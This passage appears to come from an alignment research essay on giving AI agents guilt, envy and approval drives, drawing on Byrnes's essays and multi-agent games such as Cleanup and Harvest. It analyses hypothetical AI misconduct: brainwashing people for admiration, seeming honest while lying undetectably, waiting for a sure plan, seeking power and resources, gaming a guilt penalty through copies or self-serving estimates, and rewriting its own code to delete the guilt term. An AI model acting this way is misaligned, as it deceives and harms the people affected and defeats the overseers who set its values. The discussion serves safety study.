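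In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, last revised in 2025, Byrnes sketches a simple rule for envy, in which an unhappy person gets a negative reward on noticing that someone else is happy. A matching rule for guilt might penalise an agent for being happy when someone else is not. Like the envy rule, it would compare moods instead of possessions, so an agent could avoid the penalty by cheering people up while keeping everything it has, or by staying away from anyone unhappy.

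Approval reward comes closer to what is needed. In the same essay, Byrnes describes feeling guilty when a friend is disappointed, and most of all when imagining the disappointment, which resembles guilt aversion. An agent with approval reward might refuse an unearned advantage if the people it admired thought taking it was shameful, but might be proud of taking it if they thought it was clever. Its restraint would therefore depend on the norms of the people it admired, and perhaps on being seen to follow them.

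### Whether approval would restrain a powerful agent

Byrnes worries that norm-following may depend on a slight chance of getting caught, and presents the arguments as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist first warns that a superintelligent system that craved admiration might brainwash people into adoring it. The pessimist then points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being found out and feeling ashamed. A superintelligent system could think of lies that nobody would ever detect, so it would have no such image to hold it back.

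The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, neither of whom they could brainwash. Byrnes dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, but is hardly bothered by annoying people with an opinion that seems right. This suggests the motive is more pride in honesty than fear of disapproval. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive extreme differences in power, "but it's not automatic". A system that was only afraid of getting caught would wait until it had a plan almost certain to work.

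The difficulty is producing that pride rather than just a wish to impress people. Byrnes thinks a system would find it easier to learn to seem honest than to be honest, because people react to how it comes across. The same would presumably be true of fairness. One way around this is to start from something the system likes for its own sake. Someone who loves wine tends to admire other wine lovers, and may then become proud of being a connoisseur. Byrnes hopes that a system with an innate dislike of confusion could similarly come to take pride in telling the truth.

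A guilt term might do the same for fairness. An agent that already disliked being ahead might come to admire people who turn down advantages, and to take pride in doing so itself. This goes beyond Byrnes's proposals, and Byrnes writes even of the plan for a truth-seeking system, "I hate it and expect it to fail". Still, the alternatives seem worse to Byrnes. For example, a system with only sympathy might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Byrnes would use approval to counterbalance sympathy, but does not know how strong each should be.

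An artificial agent might at least have less desire for dominance to restrain than a person does. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) suggests that people may seek dominance because of a drive to be feared, separate from the wish to be liked. Designers could leave that drive out, and the agent would then get no pleasure from being above others. It might still seek control, since money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal.

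### Whom the agent compares itself with

In Cleanup, each agent was programmed to compare itself with the other four. Outside a game, an agent would need some way of deciding whom to include. Byrnes worries that a system might care no more about people than people care about bacteria, or might waste resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes suggests using detectors for things like faces and speech to help it recognise people.

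A guilt term could also restrain an agent less if the agent counts too many others as peers. Suppose an agent has 100 units and compares itself with one person, who has nothing. Its average lead is 100. If it also counts nine copies of itself with 100 units each, its average lead falls to 10 and its guilt penalty falls by 90%, although the person still has nothing.

Designers would also have to decide which resources count as the agent's. In the games, each apple went to one agent, but a program that trades shares for a company keeps none of the profits. Such a program may never be ahead of anyone, so a guilt term that counted only its own holdings would not stop it from helping its owners dominate other people. An agent could also reduce its apparent lead by moving resources to a copy of itself or to a business it controlled.

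An agent might also avoid comparing what it has with what others have. Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (2025) argues that sympathy gives people a reason to look away from suffering, because seeing it is unpleasant. They may also come to see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant or as better off than he is. The agents in Cleanup could not avoid the comparison in these ways, because the program calculated the penalty from everyone's actual rewards. In the real world, nobody has a complete record of what everyone has. If the penalty depended on the agent's own estimates, training might teach it not to find out how little other people had, or to overestimate what they had.

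### Who sets the guilt coefficient

Hughes and colleagues tried a range of coefficients and kept the ones that gave the strongest results. Byrnes points out that programmers could also choose whose approval a system wants, while parents have little control over whom their teenagers admire. This control would make restraint easier to create in agents than in people, but the restraint would depend on whoever controlled the program. Someone who wanted an agent to help him seize power could set its guilt coefficient to zero. Competition might also lower the coefficient, since the owner of an exploitable agent has a reason to reduce its guilt.

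An agent that could rewrite its own code might remove the guilt term, depending on how it judged the change. Suppose it has a β of 0.6 and 10 units to divide with one person. An even split is worth 5 to it. Without the guilt term, it would keep all 10. By its present standards, that outcome is worth only 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4, so it should leave the term in place. But if it cares only about how much reward it will receive after the change, it should remove the term, because keeping everything would then be worth 10. Byrnes expects human-like drives to be stable if they work at all, but says he hasn't thought about this very carefully.

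### Equality by destruction

An agent with a strong aversion to being ahead can satisfy it by destroying what it has. With a β above 4/3, it would turn a 4–1 split in its favor into 0–0, as some children do with sweets. A powerful agent could destroy far more important things for the same reason. With any β above 1, it would throw away a surplus that it couldn't share.

Keeping β below 1 would prevent this waste, but it would make large groups hard to protect from taking. An agent that is ahead of everyone in a group of a thousand will take a unit from each of the others unless its β is above 0.999, so only a β between 0.999 and 1 prevents both taking and waste. Adding up the gaps instead of averaging them doesn't help, because β would then have to be between 1/1,000 and 1/999.

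Some concern for other people's welfare would widen this range. Suppose the agent values each unit that another person has at a tenth of a unit of its own. Taking from people is then less attractive even without guilt, and a β of about 0.9 is enough to stop it. The agent would still throw away its own surplus only if β were above 1. In the formula, sympathy and guilt together protect people better than guilt alone, although nobody has shown that a real agent would behave this way.

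Envy creates a different danger because it gives an agent a reason to destroy what other people have, as in the game with the apples and the button. That is a good reason to leave it out of a powerful agent. But in Harvest, the envious agents stopped the others from taking too much, so without them people would need another way to enforce limits on agents that feel no guilt.
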